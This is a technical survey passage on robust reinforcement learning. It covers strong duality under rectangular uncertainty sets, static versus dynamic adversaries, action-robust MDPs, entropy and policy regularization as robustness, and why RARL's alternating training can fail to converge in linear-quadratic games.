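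Grand-Clément proves strong duality for every compact, convex, s-rectangular uncertainty set. The standard minimax theorem does not apply to the full return, which is generally neither concave in the policy nor convex in the transition probabilities. It does apply to a single step, where the expected value is linear in the agent's action probabilities and linear in the adversary's transition probabilities. Under rectangularity, both players can choose in each state independently of the other states, so the proof can combine the single-step results. Convexity is not needed for sa-rectangular sets, because the worst transition probabilities for an action do not depend on how often the policy takes it. The adversary therefore gains nothing by seeing the policy's action probabilities first.

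Duality means that the game has an equilibrium, a policy and a set of dynamics that are best replies to each other. The robust policy is therefore optimal in one particular simulator. Training in that simulator alone is not enough, because policies that are not robust can also be optimal there. At p = 0.5 every policy has a return of 2.37, including the one that always takes action 1, but the adversary can reduce that policy's return to 0 by changing p.

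The same example shows why the best policy sometimes has to be random. A deterministic policy is always among the best against an adversary that sees the action, but a predictable policy loses to one that moves simultaneously. The optimal probabilities can be uneven and even irrational. In another example from the notes, with two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.5, the only optimal probability for the first action is √3 − 1, or about 73 percent. A policy seldom has to mix many actions, though. If one unknown number shifts all the laws at a state along a straight line, two actions are enough.

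Engineers often switch off a policy's random component before running it on a robot. A policy trained against a simultaneous adversary may lose its guarantee when they do this. In the three-state problem, the guarantee falls from 2.37 to 0.

### Static and dynamic adversaries

If the uncertainty set is rectangular and the policy is stationary, meaning that its action or action probabilities depend only on the current state, then the worst return is the same whether or not the adversary may change the dynamics during the run. This holds even though a dynamic adversary has every option that a static one has and more. Garud Iyengar proved this lemma in 2005, and *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) builds on it.

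When the agent's policy is fixed and stationary, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP. Its states are the agent's states, its actions are the transition laws the adversary may choose, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. Every such problem has a best policy that always makes the same choice in the same state. The adversary can therefore do as well as possible by using one fixed transition law in each state.

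Here "static" means that the list is fixed. The list may still assign a mass of 3 to one state and a mass of 9 to the next, so a moving robot's mass could jump at every step. The lemma compares a fixed list with a changing one, so it does not show how a constant mass compares with a changing mass.

The argument fails once the policy has memory, because the adversary's problem is then no longer an MDP over the robot's states alone. The adversary might need to respond to what the policy has learned. In the three-state problem with p at 0 or 1, a policy with memory guarantees 4.29 against a static adversary but only 2.37 against one that can change p at each visit.

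The equivalence can hold even when the agent has memory. If p may take any value from 0 to 1, a static adversary can choose 0.5, and the agent then has nothing useful to learn. Grand-Clément and colleagues show more generally that, for a compact, convex, s-rectangular set and a discounted return, a static adversary can hold an agent with unlimited memory to the same value as an adversary that reacts to the whole history.

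Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, checked the combinations systematically. They let each player use the whole history, the current state and the time, or the state alone, which makes nine pairings. For each pairing they ask whether a robust Bellman equation, like the two above, gives the right value. They do this for four settings:

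| The adversary's set | The agent's actions | Pairings in which the equation holds |
|---|---|---|
| sa-rectangular | random or deterministic | 9 of 9 |
| s-rectangular, convex | random | 9 of 9 |
| s-rectangular, not convex | random | 7 of 9 |
| s-rectangular, convex or not | deterministic only | 6 of 9 |

In all five failures, the agent has more information than the adversary. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to the agent's ability to learn the adversary's habits through a sequence of well-chosen actions. A clock alone can give the agent enough of an advantage. If p can take any fixed value from 0 to 1 and the agent may not randomize, the Bellman equation gives 0, because in each state the adversary can defeat the one action that the agent takes. But a policy that alternates between the two actions, starting with action 1, takes the better one every second time and earns at least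 0.9³ + 0.9⁷ + 0.9¹¹ + …, or about 2.12.

For an agent with memory that faces a static adversary and a nonconvex set, Wang and colleagues propose a policy that learns the dynamics as it acts. As the discount factor approaches 1, the reward lost to learning becomes negligible and the policy's guarantee approaches the best possible one. The elimination policy in Chen and colleagues' proofs about domain randomization uses the same principle.

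### Why one unknown number is hard

When a single unknown number affects every state, the adversary cannot choose each state's transitions independently, so the uncertainty set is not rectangular. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clement, 2018) gives the smallest case, with two states, one action, and the same unknown next-state distribution w in both states. The true uncertainty set contains only pairs of the form (w, w), but the smallest rectangular set around it contains every pair (w₁, w₂), including those where w₁ ≠ w₂.

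Another example from Grand-Clément's notes shows how this enlargement can lower the reward an agent can guarantee. The agent acts once, in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and one unknown p between 0 and 1 governs both states. In state 1, its best action has an expected reward of 1 − p. In state 2, it can choose a safe action with reward 0 or a gamble with expected reward 2p − 1. If the adversary can choose p separately in each state, it can set p to 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, so the agent can guarantee no more than 0. If p must be the same in both states, the agent can gamble half the time in state 2. Its expected reward is then ½(1 − p) + ¼(2p − 1), which is 0.25 for every p because a higher p lowers the reward in state 1 as much as it raises the reward in state 2.

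The best action in state 2 now depends on where the episode might have started. If every episode started in state 2, the safe action would be better, because the gamble could yield −1. A Bellman equation assigns each state a single best choice regardless of the starting point, so it cannot solve this problem.

Such links also explain why finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément's proof adapts an argument by Joel Goh and coauthors. In the example, a traveller moves between towns and earns 1 at each visit to his home town. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road, but each town must receive as much traffic as it sends out. To keep the traveller away from home for as long as possible, the adversary would send him on a tour that visits every town exactly once before returning home. With ten towns and a discount factor of 0.9, his return is then 1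 / (1 − 0.9¹⁰) = 1.54, and no permitted choice makes it lower. The adversary can reach 1.54 only if the road map has such a tour. Deciding whether one exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, for which no efficient general method is known. Without the traffic rule, the adversary could choose the probabilities at each town independently, and the problem would be easy. For example, if there were a loop of roads away from home, the adversary could keep the traveller in it forever.

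Goyal and Grand-Clement take an intermediate approach, writing each transition law as a known weighted average of a few unknown factors, each a probability distribution over next states. The adversary chooses each factor once for all the states, but independently of the other factors. For these uncertainty sets they prove duality, give an efficient algorithm and show that some deterministic policy is optimal. The model suits problems in which many states lead to similar next states, but it is a poor fit for uncertainty about a robot's mass. A robot's next position is always close to its present one, so states far apart share no next states, and the model would need about as many factors as there are distinct regions of the state space.

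### A heavier robot and a push on the foot

When engineers train a hopper for an unknown torso mass between 3 and 9, they want a policy that works for any fixed mass in that range. Suppose they let an adversary choose the mass at every step. It can make the torso heavy during the push-off and light during the landing, which no real hopper has to face. For any given policy,

worst return with the mass free to change ≤ worst return with the mass fixed ≤ return at the true mass

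A policy that guarantees 2,000 points against the changing mass will therefore score at least 2,000 on a hopper of any fixed mass in the range. But the inequality may be very loose, and a different policy may have a better worst case over fixed masses. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this objection with a pendulum whose mass and rod length the adversary can reset at each step. The paper argues that training against configurations that might never occur makes policies too conservative.

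Even the lower bound depends on finding the true worst case. A trained neural network adversary may miss it, and then the measured score is too high.

Wang and colleagues give a reason to accept a stronger adversary in some cases. A real system often has hidden variables that the simulator leaves out, so its dynamics seem to the policy to depend on the past. For example, when a motor heats up, the policy sees the same joint angles but gets less torque than it did ten minutes earlier. An adversary that reacts to the history can represent such changes, which one fixed mass cannot do.

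RARL's adversary pushes on the robot but does not set its mass, so it may be unable to reproduce an error in the mass. In the cart example, suppose the real cart weighs 1.5 kg instead of 1 kg. A force of u newtons then accelerates it at u / 1.5, and the adversary must add a force of −u/3 to reproduce this in the 1 kg simulator. Its limit is 2 newtons, so it can do this only while the policy pushes with 6 newtons or less. If the policy pushes with 10 newtons, the real next state lies outside U(s, a). The left-hand side of the inequality then no longer covers the real cart, and the score in the game gives no bound on the real return.

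Raising the limit to 3.4 newtons restores the bound for pushes of up to 10 newtons, but it also lets the adversary push the cart with 3.4 newtons while the motor is idle, which a change in mass could never do. The adversary must also know u. If it moves at the same time as the policy, it can work out u from the state when the policy is deterministic and has no memory, but not when the policy is random.

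If an adversary applies force at the wrong point, raising its force limit may not let it reproduce a change in the robot's dynamics. When a hopper's torso gets heavier, the extra load acts on the torso and bends the knee. A downward force on a foot that is already on the ground mostly presses the foot into the floor and has little effect on the knee, so the adversary's set doesn't contain the heavier hopper, however high the limit on that force. The policy might still cope with the extra mass, because training against pushes may teach it a sturdier gait. The proofs don't cover this, so it has to be tested empirically.

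### Adversaries that change the dynamics slowly

Zouitine and colleagues let the adversary change the parameters only gradually. They write ψ for the vector of parameters, such as mass and rod length, and require that

‖ψₜ₊₁ − ψₜ‖ ≤ L

The parameters never change if L is zero, and the adversary is as free as before if L is as large as the whole range. In the paper's training runs, each parameter ranges from 0 to 1 and L is 0.001, so the adversary needs a thousand steps to move the mass from one end of its range to the other. Such slow change could represent a rod that wears down or stretches.

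The rule makes the parameters allowed at each step depend on those at the previous step, which would normally invalidate the Bellman equation. The equation holds again if the state is enlarged to the pair (s, ψ) and the adversary chooses the change in ψ, which always lies in the same small ball around zero. Value iteration on this enlarged game provably converges to a single solution. The resulting policy π(s, ψ) depends on the current parameters, which a robot usually cannot measure directly.

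They also consider two policies that do not see ψ. One acts on the current state alone. The other also receives the previous state and action, from which it might infer something about ψ. The convergence theorem covers neither, and a best policy of either form may not exist. What they prove for this case is that the robust objective changes by at most L′ per time step, where

L′ = γ L_P / (1 − γ)² + L_r / (1 − γ)

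Here L_P is the most that the transition probabilities can change in one step, summed over next states, and L_r is the most that the reward can change. The bound is weak at the discount factors that roboticists use. With γ = 0.99, L_P = 0.001 and an unchanging reward, L′ is 9.9. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no return exceeds 100, and after eleven steps the bound is larger than any possible change in return. In a simulator without noise, a slightly different mass moves all the probability to a different next state, so L_P is 2 and the bound exceeds 100 after one step.

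Zouitine and colleagues also argue that limiting how fast the adversary can change the parameters should, in principle, preserve the solutions of the original problem. By Iyengar's lemma, the worst adversary for a stationary policy can be a fixed one, and a fixed adversary satisfies any such limit. They state this only for sa-rectangular sets. For a robot with an uncertain mass, the "fixed" adversary in the lemma assigns a mass to each state. When the robot moves from a state with mass 3 to a state with mass 9, that adversary breaks any limit below 6 per step. The argument therefore doesn't apply to the robots in their benchmarks, where a few shared parameters govern every state.

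### Collecting worst cases one at a time

*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* avoids the game altogether. By duality, the best guaranteed return over a rectangular set equals the optimal return in the least favourable simulator. One could therefore look for that simulator directly, solving an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem at each stage. The method, called incremental worst-case search (IWOCS), keeps a growing list of simulators:

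1. Train an optimal policy in the first simulator, and record the value of each action in each state.
2. For every state and action, take the lowest value recorded for any simulator on the list.
3. Form a candidate policy that picks the action with the highest of these lowest values.
4. Search the whole uncertainty set for the simulator in which the candidate does worst.
5. If the candidate's return there matches the recorded value at the start state, stop. Otherwise, train an optimal policy in that simulator, add it to the list and return to step 2.

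Adversarial training can fail when the policy and the dynamics change at the same time, and here the trainer never has to change both at once. Each simulator stays fixed while a policy learns in it, so any standard algorithm works. The search in step 4 is still difficult, but it is separate from the learning.

The recorded values never rise as the list grows, and they never fall below the true robust value, so they converge. As Zouitine and colleagues acknowledge, they may converge to something higher than the robust value, and the search can stall if step 4 returns a simulator already on the list.

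This happens in the three-state problem when p can be 0 or 1. In the simulator with p = 0, action 2 is worth 4.74. Action 1 is the wrong choice but is still worth 3.84, because the recorded value assumes that the agent acts optimally from the next visit on. With p = 1 the two values are swapped. Once both simulators are on the list, the lowest value of each action is 3.84, so the actions tie. The candidate policy then always takes the same action, which earns 0 in one of the two simulators. That simulator is already on the list, so the next round changes nothing. Choosing each action with probability 1/2 would guarantee 2.37, but step 3 never produces a randomized policy.

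IWOCS assumes that the set is sa-rectangular. The set in this example is not, and neither is a set of simulators that differ in one fixed mass. The recorded value of 3.84 is too high because it combines the returns of two different policies, each optimized for its own simulator. Anyone using the method on a robot should therefore rely on the return that the search in step 4 finds for the final policy, provided that the search is thorough, and not on the recorded values.

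## Proofs about adversaries that act through the agent's actions

If an adversary can interfere only with the agent's own actions, the designer chooses a single number instead of a whole set of dynamics. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines two such adversaries. The first occasionally replaces the agent's action, which gives a robust MDP that is easy to solve and has a deterministic optimal policy. The second blends its own action into the agent's at every step, and the optimal policy against it may have to be random. The uncertainty sets implied by these adversaries leave out several common simulator errors.

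### Replacing an action and blending it

Let a be the agent's action, b the adversary's, and α a number between 0 and 1. In the probabilistic action-robust MDP, the robot executes a with probability 1 − α and b with probability α. In the noisy action-robust MDP, the robot executes the weighted average (1 − α)a + αb.

Suppose motor commands range from −1 to 1, α is 0.1, the agent commands 1 and the adversary commands −1. Under the probabilistic rule, the motor receives 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. Under the noisy rule, it receives 0.8 every time. Tessler and colleagues compare the first rule to a sudden push and the second to a steady force, such as extra weight.

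### Why replacement gives a robust MDP

When the agent takes action a in state s, the probabilistic adversary changes the next-state distribution to

(1 − α) P(· | s, a) + α P(· | s, b)

and changes the expected reward to the same mixture of r(s, a) and r(s, b). The uncertainty set contains these mixtures for every b, including random choices of b. It is rectangular because the adversary chooses separately in each state, and convex because the adversary may randomize. It is also compact if the set of actions is compact and if rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with the action. The best policy in this game therefore solves a robust MDP.

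Tessler and colleagues write the possible rewards and the possible transitions as two separate sets, but the equivalence requires the same adversary action b to determine both. An adversary that could combine the lowest reward from one action with the worst next state from another would be stronger than the one in the game.

Let Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ V(s′) | s, a ] be the return from taking action a now and facing the adversary from the next step on. The robust Bellman equation is then

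V(s) = (1 − α) max over a of Q(s, a) + α min over b of Q(s, b)

The agent's choice affects only the first term and the adversary's choice affects only the second, so neither player gains by seeing the other's move. A random policy would earn an average of the Q-values of several actions, which cannot exceed the highest of those values. A deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is therefore enough.

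The robust policy can still differ from the ordinary one, because V includes the harm that the adversary may do later. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a standard test problem called cliff walking. The grid has four rows of twelve squares, with the start and the goal at the two ends of the bottom row and a cliff on the ten squares between them. Each move has a reward of −1, and a fall has a reward of −100 and sends the walker back to the start. Without an adversary, the best route takes 13 moves and runs along the edge. If α is 0.1 and the adversary always steps towards the cliff, the walker passes the ten edge squares safely only 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). A route one row higher takes two more moves, but the walker falls only if the adversary takes control twice in quick succession,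 which happens in about one crossing in ten.

### Policy iteration

Tessler and colleagues solve the probabilistic problem by repeating two steps:

1. Hold the adversary fixed and compute the agent's best policy. This is an ordinary MDP.
2. In each state, switch the adversary to the action with the lowest Q under the current values.

Because the two terms separate, the second step is a simple minimization instead of a small game in every state. Each round multiplies the largest error in V by at most γ. In a variant where the adversary moves only a fraction η of the way to its new choice, the factor becomes 1 − η + γη. At γ = 0.99, full updates cut the error to a tenth within 230 rounds, while for η = 0.1 the bound guarantees the same reduction only after about 2,300.

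The computed value approaches the true value from above, because each round the agent plays its best reply to an adversary that is not yet the worst possible. A designer who stops early will therefore overestimate the guaranteed return.

The softer version is closer to how neural networks learn. Tessler and colleagues prove that the adversary's best one-step change is also the best according to the gradient of the return. They expect small updates to tolerate errors better, but leave the error analysis open. Even a small change in the adversary can abruptly change the agent's best reply.

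### Why blending may require a random policy

The noisy adversary shifts the agent's executed action, so the return Q(s, (1 − α)a + αb) does not split into separate terms for a and b. Tessler and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a one-state problem in which actions range from −1 to 1 and the reward is the square of the executed action.

Take α = 0.1. If the agent always plays 1, the adversary plays −1, the executed action is 0.8 and the reward is 0.64. No other single action guarantees more. Now let the agent toss a fair coin between −1 and 1. The expected reward is

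½(0.9 + 0.1b)² + ½(−0.9 + 0.1b)² = 0.81 + 0.01b²

The adversary's best choice is b = 0, so the coin toss guarantees 0.81. This advantage disappears if the adversary sees the result of the toss, because it can then always push the action back towards zero. Against the probabilistic adversary, always playing 1 guarantees 0.9, and randomizing does not improve on this.

The coin toss helps because both extreme actions are good and the ones in between are bad. If Q is concave in the action, replacing a random action with its mean does not lower the expected return, whatever the adversary does, so a deterministic policy is enough. Concavity is plausible for a cart that has to brake by the right amount, but not for a robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or right.

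Policy iteration still shrinks the error by a factor of γ per round in the noisy problem, but the adversary's step becomes a one-step game over random policies. Tessler and colleagues nevertheless train deterministic neural networks for both players, using an algorithm proved only for the probabilistic problem. They describe this use as a heuristic.

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, study a problem similar to the noisy one. Their adversary adds a disturbance of at most c to each component of the action. With c = 0.1, a command of 1 can become anything from 0.9 to 1.1, which can exceed the motor's range unless the designer clips it. They look for the worst disturbance each time they update the value estimates, instead of training a second policy. They prove that repeated updates converge to the policy's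 return under its worst adversary, that policy improvement never lowers this return in any state, and that the iteration converges to the best policy. The theorems do not cover their neural-network versions, which maximize a weighted mix of ordinary and worst-case return.

### How many episodes learning takes

Policy iteration requires known transition probabilities. Liu and colleagues instead count how many episodes an agent needs to learn the best policy for the probabilistic problem from experience. They assume S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. If ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best guaranteed return, the number of episodes needed is about

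S A H³ / ε²

for ε up to H/S, leaving out constants and logarithms. Ordinary reinforcement learning has a lower bound of the same form. General algorithms for two-player games need more episodes by a factor of A or H². The probabilistic problem is cheaper because the learner has to estimate the return of each single action, not of each pair of actions.

The algorithm keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of every return. The agent chooses the action with the highest optimistic estimate, the adversary chooses the one with the lowest pessimistic estimate, and the simulator executes the adversary's choice with probability α. The gap between the two estimates at the start state bounds how far the current policy is from the best one, so the user gets this bound as a certificate along with the policy. A second algorithm stores no transition table and needs a number of episodes that grows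 with H⁵.

For a grid of 48 squares with four moves, 100 steps and ε = 1, the formula gives 192 million episodes, ignoring constant factors. A typical problem may need far fewer, because the bound must hold for the hardest problem.

Liu and colleagues call their result optimal because the problem with α = 0 is an ordinary MDP, to which the lower bound applies. This argument doesn't show that every value of α is equally hard. At α = 1, for example, the adversary controls every step, so all policies have the same return and the agent has nothing to learn.

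For other uncertainty sets, the number of samples needed for learning can depend on the size of the set. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) considers sets that limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Robust learning needs as many samples as ordinary learning when the limit is below both (1 − γ)² (0.0001 at γ = 0.99) and the smallest transition probability. When the limit is large enough, the adversary can make any possible transition certain, so the agent has to plan for the worst possible path.

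### Regularized training as robust training

Some methods solve a robust problem without training against an adversary. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness. A fair coin toss between two actions has entropy log 2, about 0.69, and a deterministic choice has entropy 0. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) prove in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that this bonus protects against a set of changes to the reward.

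Suppose the agent makes one decision between two actions, and an adversary may replace the reward r with any r̃ that satisfies

exp(r(1) − r̃(1)) + exp(r(2) − r̃(2)) ≤ 2

The original reward satisfies this condition with equality, so the adversary can lower the reward of one action only if it raises the reward of the other. A deterministic policy can lose up to 0.69, because the adversary lowers the reward of the action the policy always takes. A policy that picks each action with equal probability loses nothing. In general, the worst-case reward is the expected reward plus the policy's entropy minus log 2, so the policy that maximizes reward plus entropy also has the highest worst-case reward.

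Their result for changed dynamics requires training on a different reward. In an episode of T steps, the trainer replaces r with (1/T) log r plus the entropy of the next state. Let J̄ be the expected total of this altered reward plus the policy's entropy at each step. Then

worst-case return under r ≥ T exp( J̄ − κ )

The adversary may choose any transition probabilities p̃ whose distance from the nominal p is at most κ. Eysenbach and Levine define the distance at each step as the logarithm of the sum of p/p̃ over all actions and next states, then sum it over the episode and average over episodes. The distance is large when the adversary makes a likely transition rare. Within this limit, the adversary can make a large change in a few states or small changes in many. An extra unit of entropy in J̄ offsets one unit of κ.

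The printed theorem omits κ from the right-hand side. For a policy that tosses a coin at each of ten steps and earns 1 per step, the printed bound would guarantee a total reward of 10,240, although the actual total is 10. Restoring κ corrects the bound and, for a fixed κ, doesn't change which policy maximizes it.

The result also requires positive rewards and next states with finite entropy, which excludes noise-free simulators with continuous states. Most users of maximum-entropy learning train on r itself, and the theorem then gives a guarantee for a different reward. As Eysenbach and Levine point out, the guarantee is only a lower bound, so the policy that maximizes it may not have the best worst-case performance.

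Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, show that a penalty on the policy is exactly equivalent to uncertainty about the reward alone. If the rewards in a state may shift by a vector of length at most κ, the worst case subtracts κ‖π‖ from the expected reward, where π is the vector of action probabilities. With two actions, ‖π‖ is 1 for a deterministic choice and 0.71 for a fair coin toss.

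Uncertain transitions require a penalty that also depends on the value function V, because an error in the next state can lower the return more when values are large. If the transition table can vary within a Euclidean ball of radius κ around the nominal table, and its rows need not sum to one, the penalty is γκ‖V‖‖π‖. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) states the same equivalence between the robust value and the twice-regularized value. Applying the penalty saves computation because the trainer doesn't have to search for the worst dynamics at every update.

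| Training method | What the implied adversary may change | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic action-robust | With probability α at each step, next state and reward become those of another action | Deterministic |
| Noisy action-robust | At every step, next state and reward become those of a blended action | May be random |
| Entropy bonus, original reward | Rewards only, within a budget | Random |
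| Entropy bonus, altered reward | Transition probabilities, within an average budget; lower bound only | Random |
| Penalty on the policy | Rewards only, within a set for each state | May be random |
| Penalty on policy and value | Rewards and transition probabilities, within a set for each state | May be random |

### What one number cannot represent

Tessler and colleagues present α as a replacement for an uncertainty set. This is practical because the adversary only needs to alter commands, so the trainer does not need a simulator with adjustable physics. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't handle every kind of worst-case disturbance. In its uncertainty sets, every next state the adversary can cause is one that some action could have produced, so the method misses disturbances that lead to any other state.

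In a noise-free simulator, the probabilistic adversary cannot represent any constant error in mass. Every transition model in its set gives the nominal next state a probability of at least 1 − α. A cart that is heavier than expected does not reach that state when the motor pushes, so its dynamics lie outside the set for every α below 1.

The noisy adversary can represent some such errors. The cart in the earlier example weighs 1.5 kg but 1 kg in the simulator, and its motor can push with at most 10 newtons. A full push on the real cart therefore acts like a 6.7-newton push in the simulator. At α = 0.1 the adversary can reduce a full push only to 8 newtons, so the designer needs an α of at least 1/6. But if the real cart weighs 0.8 kg, a full push acts like 12.5 newtons, and no α is large enough, because a blend of two permitted commands never exceeds the motor's limit.

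Other changes lie outside the set for different reasons:

- **A force on a joint without a motor.** Consider a cart with a motor that balances a pole on a free hinge, with the pole's mass at its tip. If someone pushes the tip sideways while the pole is upright and still, the pole starts to tip and the cart does not move. The motor can tip the pole only by moving the cart, so no command has the same effect.
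- **A new contact.** An arm that hits a table edge missing from the simulator may stop within one time step. Its motors may be too weak to stop it that fast.
- **A delay.** If the motor executes the previous command and the policy switches from −1 to 1, the robot executes −1. The noisy adversary can reproduce this only at α = 1, where the agent has no control at all.

Raising α does not help with the first two, but it makes the agent's task harder. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024) report that strong blending can lower the average return, weak blending adds little robustness, and the best value varies between tasks. They adjust α during training according to the distance between the two players' actions. They prove convergence with α fixed for a given policy, so when α changes during training, the proof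 does not identify a single uncertainty set against which the final policy is robust.

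## Whether adversarial training reaches the equilibrium

The equivalence proofs show when a disturbance game has the same solution as a robust MDP, but they assume an exact solution to the game, which adversarial training with neural networks may not find. A policy may therefore fail on a real robot because the game was wrong, or because training never reached the equilibrium of the right game. Researchers can separate these causes in linear problems, where they can compute the equilibrium. There, RARL's alternating updates can turn a stable controller into an unstable one. More careful methods have convergence proofs in linear and small finite problems, but few of the fixes used on simulated robots have such proofs.

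### The RARL algorithm

RARL trains two neural networks, which Pinto and colleagues initialize with random parameters. At each time step, both networks receive the current state. The protagonist outputs motor commands and the adversary outputs forces, and neither receives the other's output. The simulator applies both, moves to the next state, and returns a reward of r to the protagonist and −r to the adversary.

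Training alternates between the players:

1. Hold the adversary fixed. Run a batch of episodes with both players acting, and update the protagonist to raise its return. Repeat this for a set number of updates.
2. Hold the protagonist fixed. Run new episodes and update the adversary to lower the protagonist's return, again for a set number of updates.
3. Go back to step 1.

Both players learn with trust region policy optimization, which limits how much a single update can change a policy. Pinto and colleagues chose a learned adversary because the protagonist could overfit to a fixed one.

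Pinto and colleagues set the level of robustness by limiting the adversary's force. They liken this limit to the fraction ε in CVaR, since a stronger adversary steers training towards worse episodes. The comparison is informal, and no formula converts newtons into a fraction of cases. They also warn that very large forces bias the sampled episodes so much that learning becomes unstable.

Pinto and colleagues don't solve the game exactly, because the computation would grow exponentially with the number of actions, and they don't prove that alternating between the players converges. It may not converge even if each player learns perfectly. In Grand-Clément's three-state problem, if the protagonist always takes action 1, the adversary's best reply is p = 0, where only action 2 earns a reward. The protagonist then switches to action 2, the adversary switches to p = 1, and the protagonist returns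 to action 1, so the cycle repeats forever. Choosing between the actions by coin toss would guarantee the protagonist 2.37, while each policy in the cycle guarantees 0.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) traces RARL's alternation to fictitious play, a heuristic from game theory. In fictitious play, each player usually responds to the average of the other's past choices, but RARL's players respond only to the opponent's latest policy, which makes such cycles more likely.

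### A game with one state variable

A linear-quadratic game with a single number x as its state is small enough to solve by hand. The protagonist chooses u, the adversary chooses w, and the next state and the cost of each step are

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + wₜ

cost = xₜ² + uₜ² − λ wₜ²

The protagonist minimizes the total cost and the adversary maximizes it. This game penalizes the adversary by λ for each unit of squared force instead of limiting the force, so a lower λ makes the adversary stronger.

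If both players play their best from state x, the remaining cost is P x² for some number P. Solving the one-step game gives P² − P = λ/(λ − 1). The protagonist's best policy is u = −Kx, with gain K = P − 1. K is 0.618 with no adversary, 0.725 at λ = 5, and 0.823 at λ = 3.

The adversary's payoff from one push w is P(x + u + w)² − λw², which curves downwards and has a maximum only if λ is greater than P. At λ = 2, P is also 2, so the payoff has no proper maximum. If λ is below 2, the adversary gains without limit by pushing harder.

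Suppose the simulator is wrong and the true system is xₜ₊₁ = (1 + d)xₜ + uₜ. Under u = −Kx, the state is multiplied by 1 + d − K at each step, so it converges to zero only if d lies between K − 2 and K. The table gives the total cost from x = 1 with the error d but no adversary.

| Training adversary | Gain K | Cost at d = 0 | Cost at d = −0.5 | Cost at d = 0.5 | Stable for d between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
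| None | 0.618 | 1.62 | 1.40 | 6.22 | −1.382 and 0.618 |
| λ = 5 | 0.725 | 1.65 | 1.61 | 3.82 | −1.275 and 0.725 |
| λ = 3 | 0.823 | 1.73 | 1.87 | 3.10 | −1.177 and 0.823 |

The stable range is always 2 wide. A stronger adversary shifts it upwards, which widens the margin for systems that run away faster than the simulator predicts and narrows the margin for systems that run away more slowly. The policy trained at λ = 3 halves the cost at d = 0.5 and raises it by about a third at d = −0.5.

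The game does guarantee stability when these errors are small enough. The equilibrium policy keeps the sum of x² + u² below P x₀² + λ Σ w² for every sequence of disturbances, where x₀ is the starting state. An error d has the same effect as a disturbance w = dx, so the inequality implies that the system is stable whenever λd² is less than 1 + K². This covers every d between −0.748 and 0.748 at λ = 3, and every d between −0.552 and 0.552 at λ = 5. These ranges are valid but narrower than the true ones in the table. The game is therefore a reasonable choice for modest errors in this small problem, and the remaining question is whether training finds K.

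### How alternating updates lose a stable policy

Suppose that λ is 3 and the adversary starts by applying no force. RARL's first phase then trains the protagonist to K = 0.618, which is stable. In the next phase the adversary can choose w = 0.618x, which exactly cancels the protagonist's action, so the state never moves. At every step the protagonist loses 1.382x² and the adversary is penalized 1.146x² for its force, which leaves the adversary a net gain of 0.236x². Because this continues forever, the adversary's total payoff has no upper limit, so it has no best reply.

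The same calculation for other gains shows that, for K up to 1, the adversary has a finite best payoff only if K is greater than 1/√(λ − 1). The threshold is 0.5 at λ = 5 and 0.707 at λ = 3. A protagonist with K = 0.618 can therefore train safely against the weaker adversary (λ = 5) but not the stronger one (λ = 3).

Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), found this failure in linear-quadratic games generally. They gave both players exact gradients, so sampling noise could not be the cause. In one example, a system with a single state variable has an equilibrium gain of −5.4957. Training started from a gain of −4.6, which shrinks the state to 0.63 of its size at every step when there is no disturbance. Against this gain the adversary had no best reply, and its updates moved straight towards instability even with a step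 size of 10⁻¹⁰.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a better starting gain of −6.6, to which the adversary has a best reply. The adversary found this reply within 100 updates. They then froze the adversary and trained the protagonist, and the protagonist's own updates led to instability. This happened because the protagonist minimizes a zero-sum objective that subtracts a penalty on the adversary's force. The frozen adversary was pushing with 2.56 times the state, so the objective subtracted 13.6x² for its force and added only x² for the state. The protagonist could therefore lower the objective by keeping the state large. An adversary that was free to respond would have stopped applying such a heavily penalized force.

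Alternation can also fail more gradually. Suppose the players in the one-variable game take turns finding their exact best replies to each other. Near the equilibrium, each full round multiplies the protagonist's error in K by −1/(λ − 2). The error shrinks to a third of its size each round at λ = 5, stays the same size at λ = 3, and grows below 3. At λ = 2.5, the equilibrium gain is 0.884, and the adversary has a finite best reply only if the gain is above 0.816. If the gain starts at 0.86, it moves to 0.935 and then to 0.783, where the adversary has no finite best reply and training breaks down.

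These results apply to an adversary whose objective penalizes the force it uses. RARL caps the force instead, so the protagonist isn't rewarded when the adversary uses it. A cap doesn't prevent cycles like the one in the three-state problem, however, and a capped push can still knock over a walking robot. The linear examples show that alternating training can fail even with exact gradients and a single state variable, but not how often it fails on a simulated walker.

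### Conditions that restore convergence

Zhang and colleagues prove that their method converges under two conditions. The protagonist must start from a robustly stabilizing gain, meaning one that stabilizes the system and keeps the adversary's best payoff finite. It must also take one small step at a time, and the adversary must find its best reply again after each step. Zhang and colleagues call this a double-loop algorithm because each protagonist update includes a complete training run for the adversary.

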